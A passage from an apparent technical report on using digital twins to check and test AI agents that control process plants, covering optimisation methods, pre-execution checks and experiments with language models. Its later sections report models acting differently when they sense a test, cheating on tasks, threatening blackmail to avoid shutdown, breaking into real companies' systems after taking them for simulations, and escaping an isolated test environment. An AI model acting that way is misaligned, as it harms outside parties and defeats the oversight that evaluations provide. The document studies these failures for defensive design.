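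Engineers can restrict the agent's moves without knowing where the twin is wrong. The fish's designers let the policy adjust only a handful of swimming parameters, so the simulator had to be accurate only for the motions those parameters could produce. In a plant, the usual restriction is on the size of each step. *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (Marchetti, François and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that divides the plant's actual improvement after each move by the improvement the model predicted. If the ratio is high, the next step is allowed to be larger. If it is low, the plant returns to the previous setting and the permitted step shrinks. This works well when trouble develops gradually, but a small step can still cross a sharp threshold, such as the temperature at which a liquid starts to foam.

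Measurements taken during a search help most when they change where the agent looks next. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave optimisers a neural network that predicts an aircraft wing's performance in about a second, and 32 runs of a detailed airflow simulation, each taking about 30 processor-core hours. One optimiser submitted the 32 wings with the best predictions, and only 0, 26 or 37% gave a valid result, depending on the load on the wing. Using the simulation results to reorder a fixed list of candidates barely helped, but an optimiser that used them to generate new designs reached 4, 77 and 77% at the same loads. An invalid result doesn't prove that a wing is bad, since the simulation software can fail on unusual shapes.

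### Modifier adaptation

Process engineers have worked on optimising plants with imperfect models since the 1970s. The most obvious method is to recalibrate the model, optimise again and repeat. This works only if some set of parameter values gives the model the same optimum as the plant, and changing those values can't add a reaction that the model omits.

Modifier adaptation leaves the parameters alone and corrects the optimisation problem. Let u be the setpoint and uk its current value. The model predicts a cost Φ(u), which the optimiser minimises, and a limited quantity G(u), which must not exceed zero. After measuring the plant at uk, engineers replace these with:

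corrected cost = Φ(u) + λΦ · (u − uk)

corrected limit = G(u) + ε + λG · (u − uk) ≤ 0

The term ε is the plant's measured value of G at uk minus the model's value. Each λ is the plant's gradient, or slope, at uk minus the model's. The optimiser solves the corrected problem, the plant moves to the new setpoint, and engineers measure again.

If the setpoints settle, the corrected model has the same slopes as the plant at that point and the same value for the limited quantity. Since the optimiser finds no better move in the corrected model, the plant also meets the first-order conditions for an optimum. Marchetti and colleagues present this as the method's main attraction because it holds even when the model's equations are wrong.

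Suppose the heated tank earns the most at 74 °C, and its hourly profit at temperature u is (u − 74)² dollars below that maximum. The model wrongly puts the best temperature at 78 °C. At 70 °C, the plant's profit rises by $8 an hour per degree. If the model's profit curve has the same curvature as the plant's, its slope there is $16 an hour per degree. Correcting that slope from 16 to 8 moves the model's optimum from 78 °C to the true optimum of 74 °C in one step. If the curvatures differ, the first step misses 74 °C.

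| Curvature of the model's profit curve | Successive setpoints (°C) |
|---|---|
| Twice the plant's | 70, 72, 73, 73.5 |
| Same as the plant's | 70, 74, 74, 74 |
| Half the plant's | 70, 78, 70, 78 |
| Opposite sign | Runs to the edge of the permitted range |

In the third case, moving only half of each proposed step would take the tank straight to 74 °C, although nobody knows the right fraction in advance. Smaller steps don't help in the fourth case, where the model has a valley where the plant has a peak. Dake and colleagues warn that neural-network models may have the wrong curvature even when they fit the data well.

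The plant can also break a limit before the setpoints settle. Suppose the limit on the tank's unwanted by-product is 1.6 times the rate at 70 °C. Even after correction at 70 °C, the model that fits a straight line to the by-product predicts 1.55 times that rate at 78 °C, but the plant's actual figure is 1.74. The first move to 78 °C would therefore break the limit, although the final setpoint of 74 °C would be well within it. Engineers can keep a larger back-off from the limit during these early moves.

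The plant's slopes are the hardest part to obtain. The direct method is to nudge one setpoint, wait for the plant to settle and measure the change in profit. The tank takes about 100 minutes to settle, so a similar process with ten setpoints would need nearly 17 hours of tests for each correction. The effect of a small nudge can be lost in measurement noise, but a larger nudge disturbs production and makes the slope estimate less accurate.

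Engineers can reduce the work by measuring slopes only in the few directions that matter most. Marchetti and colleagues say others have used this method to optimise a power-generating kite. *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes* (2021) suggests avoiding slopes altogether by fitting a statistical model to the differences between the plant and the original model. The agent then searches a second learned model, which can also have errors that make a setting look better than it is.

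## Testing each proposed action in the twin first

A pre-execution check runs a proposed action in the twin and tests the predicted result against limits before the plant receives the command. If the result fails, software sends the agent the reason, and the agent tries again. In simulated plants, this loop has stopped language models from making faults worse. The check works badly when the agent and the twin have the same error, because the simulation then makes the faulty action look correct. In the largest comparison so far, written rules that need no simulation did about as well as a perfect twin.

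### From deviation to command

Suppose the heated tank is running at 70 °C with a scaled coil that can deliver at most 110 kW. The incoming liquid cools from 20 to 15 °C, so holding 70 °C now takes 115.5 kW. The local controller opens the steam valve fully, but the tank temperature falls towards 67.4 °C.

Monitoring software first has to distinguish this fall from noise. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant where the software waits for three abnormal readings in a row, half a minute apart, before confirming a fault. In tests, it confirmed a failed pump after 2 minutes and a slowly failing valve after 8.5 minutes.

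The agent then proposes an action, perhaps raising the tank's setpoint to 73 °C. Software copies the plant's current state into the twin, including the weak coil, applies the new setpoint and runs the simulation forward. The simulated temperature doesn't rise, because the steam valve is already fully open. The check rejects the proposal and returns an explanation that the valve is at its limit and the tank would settle at 67.4 °C.

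With that information, the agent proposes cutting the flow from 0.5 to 0.4 kg/s. At that flow, the tank needs only 92.4 kW, and in the simulation it returns to 70 °C after about nine minutes. The change passes the check, and the control system receives the new flow setpoint. If no proposal passes within a fixed number of attempts, a fallback, such as a conventional controller or an operator, takes over.

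Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, expect an agent to reach a good proposal much faster after a rejection that includes the limit, the size of the breach and the equipment involved than after a plain "no". They give no measurements of this effect. For slow changes, they also recommend comparing the plant with the twin's prediction after the command is sent.

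The check can only find problems that its tests cover. Suppose the steam valve sticks fully open at the lower flow. The liquid would eventually reach 80.5 °C, just above the spoilage limit, but would take more than two hours to pass 80 °C. A simulation that ran for 30 minutes, as in OperAItor, would end at 74 °C and show nothing wrong.

Fixed rules can check, without a simulation, whether a named valve exists, whether a setpoint is in the permitted range and whether the plant may move from its present operating mode to the proposed one. These checks take almost no time, so the agent can make many attempts. However, they would have passed the 73 °C setpoint, because the value itself is valid.

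### A clogged pipe and two heaters

*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole loop on a small mixing module, which fills three tanks with liquid and pumps their contents one after another into a fourth. A pipe clogged, and the right response was to raise the power of the main pump. The language model had to recognise the problem from sensor readings and then set the pump and valves. The researchers described the plant to the model in three different ways.

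| Description of the plant | GPT-4o: correct actions | GPT-4o: retries | GPT-4o mini: correct actions | GPT-4o mini: retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15 of 15 | 1 | 13 of 15 | 6 |
| State diagram and piping drawing | 14 of 15 | 5 | 13 of 15 | 9 |
| Simulation code | 12 of 15 | 6 | 12 of 15 | 10 |

All of GPT-4o's errors were failures to adjust the pump. The simulation code contained the most detail, but it took five times as much input as the plain text and gave the worst results. Gill and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included little Modelica, the language the code was written in. The experiment covered only one fault, so a difference of one or two actions means little. The "plant" that received the approved actions was also a simulation, so the experiment couldn't test how well the loop works when the twin is wrong.

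In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested a language model on real hardware: two small heaters on laboratory circuit boards, with a fan pointed at one of them. The model had to hold the average temperature at a target by choosing the power of each heater. For comparison, they ran the same task on a twin of the heaters and with a conventional PID controller.

The average error on the hardware was 1.03 °C with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 °C with PID. On the twin, it was 0.62 °C with GPT-3.5 and 0.21 °C with PID. PID, the conventional controller, was more accurate in both settings, and both controllers did worse on real equipment. The newer GPT-4o had a larger error on the twin than GPT-3.5, at 0.82 °C.

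The language models were also poor at predicting the effect of their own actions. In one example, the true temperature rose by only about half a degree in 30 seconds, and the forecast was 3.3 °C too high. In their written working, the models sometimes ignored heat losses or treated the whole 30 seconds as a single step. A simulator avoids these particular mistakes, which is a good reason to use it for forecasting instead of the language model.

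### Reasoning delay

Unlike a simulation, a plant can't be paused while an agent reasons. In the heater experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated heaters while the language model worked, but the real heaters stayed on at their last setting. When the model revised a rejected proposal, the real temperatures therefore no longer matched the expected ones. The researchers think this conflicting information caused extra retries. The mean reasoning time was 34 seconds on the hardware and 12 seconds on the twin. GPT-3.5 needed 59 retries on the hardware and 19 on the twin, although those totals aren't adjusted for any difference in the number of decisions.

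A slow model can be accurate and still control badly. In an earlier heater test by Vyas and Mercangöz, in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, the task was to switch heaters on below 25 °C and off above 27 °C for 40 minutes. After retries, GPT-4 made the right choice 96% of the time and GPT-4o mini 90%. But GPT-4 made only 128 decisions, about one every 19 seconds, while GPT-4o mini made 394. The temperature was outside the range for 22 minutes under GPT-4 and for 16 minutes under GPT-4o mini. (An ordinary thermostat could follow the same rule almost instantly.)

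Checking an action in the twin adds to the delay. In one set of OperAItor runs, a decision by the small model GPT-5 nano took 21 seconds on average without the check and 167 seconds with it. If the steam failed on the heated tank, the liquid would cool by 4 °C in 167 seconds, and the state the simulation started from would be out of date.

Mistral 7B, which ran on a local graphics processor, averaged 405 seconds per decision with the twin. In one of the test scenarios, a failed pump shuts down the plant in just under seven minutes if nobody acts. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the plant during every decision, so their results don't show the effect of this delay. If the plant had kept running, the right command might have arrived as it was shutting down.

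Engineers can reduce the problem by starting the simulation from a forecast of the plant's state at the time the command will arrive. They can also make every approval expire if the plant moves too far from that forecast. Gill and colleagues suggest running simulations in parallel or replacing them with fast surrogates, which introduce their own errors.

### Newer models and other kinds of check

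GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have been superseded, so the 2025 error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) again used a simulated mixing module, with ten runs for each of five kinds of fault. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the plant in all 50 runs without a retry, and GPT-4o mini did so in 41. Monitoring software identified the fault for the models, so the task was easier than in 2025.

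When the main pump had degraded, GPT-4o mini activated all the right equipment but often made the same mistake of switching on the degraded pump as well. Retrying corrected only four of the nine runs in which the model made a mistake. Retrying works well for slips, but errors that come from misinterpreting the task tend to recur.

OperAItor allows a fuller comparison of checks. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a reactor and a distillation column with 20 combinations of faults. Without an agent, 18 of them ended in a plant stop. The researchers then tried agents with five arrangements:

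- no check beyond whether the control system could carry out the command
- a second call to the same language model, acting as a judge
- a 30-minute run in the twin
- rules that require the agent to cite trusted measurements, name the hazard, have the necessary authority and follow plant procedures
- the same rules followed by a run in the twin

| Plant stops in 20 scenarios | No check | Judge | Twin | Rules | Rules and twin |
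|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions only at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from having an agent at all. Checks made a clear difference only when GPT-5 nano could keep intervening and when the agent used Llama, the weakest model. The researchers ran each combination once, so a gap of one or two stops could be chance. Llama's gain under the rules may also be partly due to the form the agent had to fill in, which could have guided it towards a usable command.

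The twin in these tests was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its faults, and no real twin is that accurate. Even so, in three of the five rows, the agent did no better when its actions were checked in the twin than when they were not.

Testing actions in the twin first did prevent some bad decisions. In one scenario, a drum of liquid was leaking, and GPT-5 nano, acting without the twin, lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at 23 minutes, when it would have run for 46 with no agent. With the twin, the agent cut production and changed a temperature setpoint, and the liquid lasted until the leak ended.

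All four language models are small, and a frontier model might need less checking. But in a side experiment on selected failures, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a draining drum, even when their instructions included the relevant information.

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The model is confined to an observation layer, where it reads plant data and suggests actions but can't send commands. Conventional software checks each suggestion against the plant's piping diagram and a list of forbidden actions. For example, it checks whether the named valve exists, whether anything can move it and what lies downstream. Separate conventional software executes the approved actions.

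In Schall's simulated scenarios, the language model proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70% of runs, and the checks caught every one in the categories they covered. This is strong evidence that the software works but weaker evidence of safety, because someone had to think of each category in advance. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) recommends combining the approaches, with a twin that runs in step with the plant and returns counterexamples to the language model, and a certified control layer that guarantees the final execution.

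### When attempts run out

Gill and colleagues write that if the agent finds no valid action, a safety system takes over and either shuts the plant down or calls for manual intervention. In their published algorithm, however, a step labelled "Force execution" sends the rejected action to the plant after the last permitted retry. This was harmless in a simulation, but on real equipment the same algorithm would let a rejected action through once the retries ran out.

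The heater software had a similar flaw. The general design hands control to a cautious fallback or a person when the attempts run out, but in the experiment the software applied the "best available" action instead. The 2026 design for the mixing module again specifies handing control to the safety system.

In OperAItor, the agent is allowed four proposals per decision. If the rules reject all four, the plant receives no new command, and its ordinary controls and safety system continue to operate. If none of the four achieves a full recovery in the twin, the twin-based check still sends the best one, provided the simulation predicts that it will do better than no action. In the runs with repeated decisions, the twin accepted the agent's first proposal as a full recovery only 3% of the time, so the check often relied on this fallback.

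When nobody intervened, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios, so sending no action is not necessarily the cautious choice. Vyas and Mercangöz found four scenarios with failed condenser cooling in which none of the single actions they evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. In those scenarios, an agent that keeps trying to save production only delays a controlled shutdown.

The right fallback therefore depends on why the agent was acting. If the agent was looking for a more profitable temperature, the heated tank can safely stay at its old setpoint. If it was responding to a steam valve stuck open, the old setpoint won't help, and the fallback has to shut off the steam another way or call an operator.

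### How many unsafe actions pass

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, and the check passes 5% of the unsafe actions and 95% of the safe ones. The plant then receives 5 unsafe actions and 855 safe ones, so about 1 approved action in 170 is unsafe. If the agent took one approved action an hour, an unsafe one would reach the plant about once a week.

Suppose the check shares a bias with the agent, for example because both rely on the same faulty thermometer, and half of the unsafe proposals pass. Of the 905 actions that reach the plant, 50 are then unsafe, which is about 1 in 18 and more than one a day.

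| Unsafe proposals | Check | Unsafe share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Passes 5% of unsafe proposals | 1 in 172 |
| 10% | Passes 50% because of a shared bias | 1 in 18 |
| 70% | Passes 5% | 1 in 9 |
| 10% | Two independent checks, each passing 5% | 1 in 3,250 |

The 70% in the third row is the worst rate Schall observed. A good check can't fully make up for an agent that is usually wrong. In the last row, a second check cuts the risk by a factor of almost 20, but it would add nothing if it missed the same proposals as the first.

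These pass rates are illustrations. Vyas and Mercangöz counted plant stops and did not measure how often their checks approved a bad action. In a separate test, they had an agent submit deliberately inadmissible proposals, and the rules blocked the agent in 12 of 20 cases.

Retries raise the risk further. If an agent makes five unsafe proposals in a row and the check evaluates each independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. With the shared bias, that chance is 97%.

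Retries are rarely independent in practice. In another part of their 2025 study, Vyas and Mercangöz asked Llama 3.2 to find a route through a map of plant states. On the largest maps, it succeeded at the first attempt 25% of the time. Five independent retries would have raised the success rate to about 82%, but it rose only to 30%. Some maps were probably harder than others, and the model often resubmitted routes that the check had already rejected.

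If an agent resubmits an unsafe proposal almost unchanged, the check will usually reject it again, and the risk stays near 5%. The risk could exceed 23% if the agent uses the reasons for rejection to find a gap in the check, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting retries by how often the same type of failure recurs, instead of by a simple count of attempts. An agent that breached the same temperature limit twice would then lose its remaining attempts.

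### What makes a check independent

If an agent has chosen a setpoint by searching the twin, running that setpoint in the same twin again will give the same prediction. The second run might catch a command that software garbled in transit, but it can't catch an error in the twin. A check for such errors needs information that the agent didn't use.

A second twin may not catch a sensor error that affects both twins. Even if the two used different equations, if both relied on readings from a thermometer that reads 3 °C low, both would show a setpoint of 78 °C as safe and the product would spoil. A second thermometer would help more in this case than a second twin.

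Vyas and Mercangöz warn that an agent and a judge that use the same language model may make correlated errors. In two of their five sets of runs, the judge increased the number of plant stops. It passed some proposals that led to shutdowns and rejected others that could have helped. A judge model from another company might share fewer of the agent's mistakes, but language models learn from much the same text, so engineers should measure how often the two make the same mistakes before relying on that judge.

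Rules and drawings can also contain errors that affect both the agent and the check. If both use a piping diagram that still shows a removed valve, the check will confirm that the valve exists. Looking for a live signal from the valve would expose the mistake.

The twin can also test the wrong action. Ko and Lin asked their system to give priority to instruments other than scissors. The language model translated this into a first-come, first-served rule, which the twin then tested. Across their experiments, all 12 outputs checked for format were valid, but 13 of the 27 cases checked for meaning were wrong. An operator could catch such errors by reading the translated request before the simulation starts. This would also save time, since each simulation took 164 seconds on average.

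Independence is hardest to judge when a language model has written part of the twin. Xia used language models to generate standard digital descriptions of equipment, and other researchers use them to build simulations. Ko and Lin describe one such system, FactoryFlow, which separates the structure of the simulation from the fitting of its parameters and assembles the twin from components that people have already validated. This gives the language model fewer chances to introduce errors in the physics.

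In the heater forecasts, the language models sometimes left out heat losses. If the same model had also written the twin and left them out there, the simulation would have matched the forecast, both would have been 3.3 °C too high, and the heaters would have been left too cold. If a model left the heat released by a chemical reaction out of both the forecast and the twin, the predicted temperature would be too low, and a setting that overheated the reactor would pass the check.

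Engineers can test a twin written by a language model against physical laws and against measurements the model has never seen. The OperAItor simulator comes with 178 automated tests, some of which check that no material appears or vanishes. Those checks would catch a missing flow but not a wrong reaction rate. If the language model also writes the tests, it may leave out the same physics, so a person who knows the plant should write at least some of them.

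## Whether an agent behaves in the plant as it did in the twin

Engineers also use a twin to test the agent. If an agent handles 300 simulated disturbances without spoiling a batch, they may decide that it is ready for the plant. That decision is sound only if the twin is accurate and the agent acts in the plant as it did in the simulation. A trained controller may receive measurements unlike any in its training, and a language model may act differently when it seems to be in a test. A model can also mistake the real world for a simulation, as two models did in 2026 when they broke into real companies' computer systems.

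### Inputs the controller never met

Suppose the heated tank's twin has exact physics but gives a noise-free temperature reading every ten seconds. When the steam fails, the liquid cools by 0.25 °C between readings. A reinforcement-learning controller may learn that a drop of this size always means a steam failure, and respond by cutting the flow. The real thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. Even if the liquid stays at exactly 70 °C, about one reading in five will be at least 0.25 °C lower than the one before, and the controller will keep cutting the flow even though the steam has not failed.

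Agents for air traffic control have the same problem. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, warn that many machine-learning methods memorise the exact flight paths of a noise-free simulation and then cope poorly with real traffic. Their twin therefore varies the aircraft's speeds, climb rates and response delays. Agents also receive a wind forecast, but not the wind that moves the simulated aircraft.

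This variation covers only what engineers thought to include. In the airspace twin, they still have to set up radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand. On the tank, a broken thermometer wire might produce a reading of 0 °C, or the reading might stick at its last value. A neural network will output a valve position for any numbers it receives, without flagging those unlike its training data. Ordinary software can block a reading of 0 °C before it reaches the controller, but a reading stuck at 70 °C looks normal.

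### When a model recognises a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A language model has learned about tests from its training text, whereas a controller that receives only temperatures and flows has no concept of a test. A twin also offers plenty of clues, which may include a clock that runs fast, readings that are too clean, and faults that follow one another more quickly than in any real plant.

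AI developers reported a good deal of evaluation awareness in their models in 2026. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the rates in Claude Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized", so engineers who read only the model's written reasoning would miss some cases. Anthropic also examines activity inside its models, and found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

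OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored. In it, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Apollo Research, an independent tester with early access to Astra, said the model recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to the news site Transformer.

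Two experiments give some idea of the effect on behaviour. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes one by Anthropic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so at first, but it sometimes threatened blackmail after researchers suppressed internal activity linked to ideas such as "fake" and "fictional".

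The other comes from a blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), in which peralice gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice began the prompt with a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

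If engineers had tested Fable 5.2 only with that sentence in the prompt, they would have estimated its cheating rate at 7%, and more tests of the same kind would have made them more confident in the wrong number. Likewise, 300 tests in a twin without a failure can support a claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, but only in situations that the agent treats the same way it treated the tests.

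None of these models was choosing a tank temperature, and suspecting a test seems unlikely to change an agent's choice between 72 and 75 °C. The results are more relevant to conduct, such as whether an agent works around a blocked command or reports a check it never ran. Engineers can test whether their own agent behaves differently by giving it the same plant state many times, labelled as the twin in half the runs and as the live plant in the other half, with its commands blocked throughout. If its proposals differ between the two labels by more than they vary under a single label, results from the twin are a poor guide to how the agent will behave in the plant.

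### When a model takes the real world for a simulation

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. In two of them, the model had concluded that its surroundings were simulated. The incidents happened outside industry, while Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills in exercises built by another company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

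Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, after a review of 141,006 test runs. In September, it added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abort the task | Treated them as part of the exercise |
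| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised the company as real, but assumed it was a permitted target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Decided that it was on a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |

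In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, since the models had believed what the prompt told them. By September it had changed its view and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for pursuing the task recklessly, even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

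The change of view rests partly on experiments where researchers re-ran the models from points in the original transcripts. When they edited the evidence to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it stopped only about 5.5% of the time when researchers re-ran it from that point.

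Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but it suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. If so, training a language-model agent in a plant's twin could strengthen this tendency, particularly if the agent can try harmful actions there without a penalty.

Testing for this mistake is difficult. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so the figures are an uncertain guide to what the models would do on real systems.

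### Separating twin access from plant access

An industrial agent could make the same mistake because the same command may reach either the twin or the plant, depending on a setting. In sample code from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, the line that connects to a robot arm contains the argument mode="real". Anthropic is previewing the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification through which agents can operate laboratory and manufacturing equipment. Strands describes the standard's two basic commands as "read" and "write". Engineers could easily give a simulated device the same two commands, which would be convenient for testing. But a command to write a setpoint of 90 °C would then look the same whether it went to the twin or the plant.

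An agent exploring the tank's twin might try 90 °C to see how much by-product forms. This is a reasonable experiment in the twin, but it spoils a real batch if the command goes to the real tank by mistake. The reverse error is dangerous too. An agent responding to a real fault might send its commands to the twin, where the temperature returns to normal while the real tank continues to overheat.

Telling the agent which system it is connected to won't prevent either error, because the person who writes the instructions may also be wrong, as Anthropic's prompts were for months. Opus 4.7 also attacked a company it knew to be real, so even an agent with correct information may misjudge what it is allowed to do.

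The separation should therefore rest on credentials and network design. The software that runs experiments should have accounts that work only on the twin's server, and the machines it can read should hold no plant passwords. The network should have no route from the twin to the plant's controllers. The twin still needs live measurements, which can reach it through a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction. If an agent will control the plant in closed loop, its commands can go through a separate gateway that holds the only plant credentials and rejects requests from the software that runs experiments.

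Engineers also need to test these barriers. Before each round of experiments, they can send a harmless command from the twin's side and confirm that it fails. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made similar changes after an incident involving agents it had deliberately given internet access. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter controls on that access and live monitoring of tests.

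The monitor should judge the commands and their effects and give little weight to the agent's explanation. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning. The reasoning had led it to classify the environment as simulated.

Network barriers can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An ordinary plant agent is much less likely to attempt this than a model told to hack, but a plant still needs limits that work if a stray command gets through.

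### Approving the twin and the agent together

Even with the right connections, a sound twin and a sound agent may work badly together. Pepper and colleagues say it is unclear whether engineers should assure the two separately or jointly, and they leave joint assurance to later work.

Assessing the twin and the agent separately saves a lot of effort, because developers have used the airspace twin to build five mature agents and repeating the whole assessment for every new version of each would be slow. Separate assessment also lets assessors concentrate on the agent. In January and August 2025, they examined agents in the twin much as they would examine trainee controllers, with three 30-minute runs each. One rules-based agent went from "Unsatisfactory" in all four areas to "Satisfactory" in three.

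The same twin might be good enough for one agent and dangerous for another, depending on how often each checks its plan against the real system. When the twin predicts the rate of descent of a Boeing 737-800, its average error is 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model. If an error of 566 feet per minute persisted, it would use up the usual 1,000 feet of vertical separation in under two minutes. An agent that compares its plan with the radar every few seconds could correct the error long before then, but one that issues an instruction and doesn't check the radar again for two minutes could not.

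Slow updates can cause trouble even when the twin's predictions are accurate. Suppose the tank's twin updates its temperature estimate every ten minutes, which is frequent enough for planning. An agent that raises the setpoint slightly each minute until the temperature reaches its target may work well in a simulation that updates every few seconds. The same agent connected to the slower twin could raise the setpoint ten times before the temperature estimate reflects the first change.

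Engineers can reasonably assess the twin once and reuse that evidence for several agents. But before an agent acts on the plant, engineers should test it together with the twin, using the exact versions of both that will run and the speed at which they will run.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives live data from the plant and chooses actions as if it were in control, but the software only records them while operators run the plant as usual. This exposes the agent to real noise, missing readings and network delays at no risk to the product. Engineers can see whether it responds in time, keeps its outputs within limits and behaves as it did in the twin.

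When the agent only proposes actions and operators make the decisions, engineers can't see what its actions would have done. If the agent proposes 75 °C and the operator stays at 70 °C, the agent's next reading comes from a tank at 70 °C. The agent never faces the conditions it would have created, and its errors can't build up from one step to the next. If it makes a decision every hour for 90 days and agrees with the operators 95% of the time, there will be 108 disagreements out of 2,160 decisions, with no record of how the agent's choices would have turned out. Engineers can estimate those outcomes in the twin, but the estimates then depend on the twin's accuracy.

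Shadow running can also make a good agent look bad. A controller that adds up past errors, as PID does, will keep increasing its output if its target is 75 °C and the tank stays at 70 °C. After an hour, it may be commanding the steam valve to open fully. A language-model agent might conclude that the valve is stuck or that it is in a test. Engineers can reduce the problem by telling the agent what the operators did, although this also reveals that the agent isn't in control.

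As a compromise, the airspace twin can replay live traffic and simulate only the aircraft that enter a sector an agent controls. It simulates each of these aircraft until it leaves the airspace. The agent then sees simulated consequences of its decisions, but the replayed aircraft can't respond to those decisions because they follow the paths of real flights.

A short trial will probably miss rare faults. If a particular fault occurs about once a year, a three-month trial has a 22% chance of including it. Engineers can add simulated faults to the live data, but they have to take the plant's response from a model.

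Only real changes to the plant, such as those in the advisory months at ENEOS, can show how it responds to the agent.

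## How a wrong action spreads and what stops it

A wrong setpoint does little harm if a safeguard that doesn't depend on the twin acts before the plant crosses a limit. Process plants already have several such safeguards, from caps on setpoints to valves that open under pressure alone. They protect people well as long as the agent doesn't cause upsets much more often than ordinary control did and the safeguards don't rely on the same faulty data as the twin. They protect the product, the equipment and the environment much less.

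### From one thermometer to the rest of the plant

Suppose the heated tank's thermometer again reads 3 °C low, so the twin shows 70 °C when the liquid is at 73 °C. The agent raises the setpoint to 78 °C, and the local controller heats the liquid to 81 °C, just above the spoilage limit. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, calls the first half of this chain a "sensing-to-cognition" cascade, in which a bad sensor corrupts the software's picture of the world. The second half is a "cognitive-to-kinetic" cascade, in which the software's mistake causes physical harm.

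The tank now sends 1.8 tonnes of spoiled liquid an hour to the next unit. The unwanted by-product forms twice as fast with every 10 °C of warming, so it now forms 74% faster than it did at 73 °C.

Many plants separate unused material from the product and send it back to the start. If this recycle stream returns 80% of the by-product to the tank, the extra by-product caused by a wrong temperature setpoint builds up with each pass. Only 20% of the eventual rise appears after the first pass, and 89% after the tenth. At two hours a pass, ten passes take 20 hours, and the by-product takes just as long to clear after someone corrects the temperature. An operator who looks at the separator the next morning may not connect the buildup with a setpoint that changed the day before.

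The error can also reach equipment that never touches the liquid. If a new coil can deliver up to 200 kW, the controller draws almost 90 kW more than before while it heats the tank, from a steam main that other units share. If the pressure in the main drops, the other controllers open their valves to compensate, which lowers it further. A unit whose valve is already fully open cools, and its twin might misattribute the cooling to scale on the coil and recalibrate itself accordingly.

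The variables of the reactor in *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020) are coupled in the same way, so a change in one affects the others and the behaviour of the whole process. That study is about hackers, but a bad setpoint spreads the same way whether a hacker or an AI agent sends it.

### How much time there is

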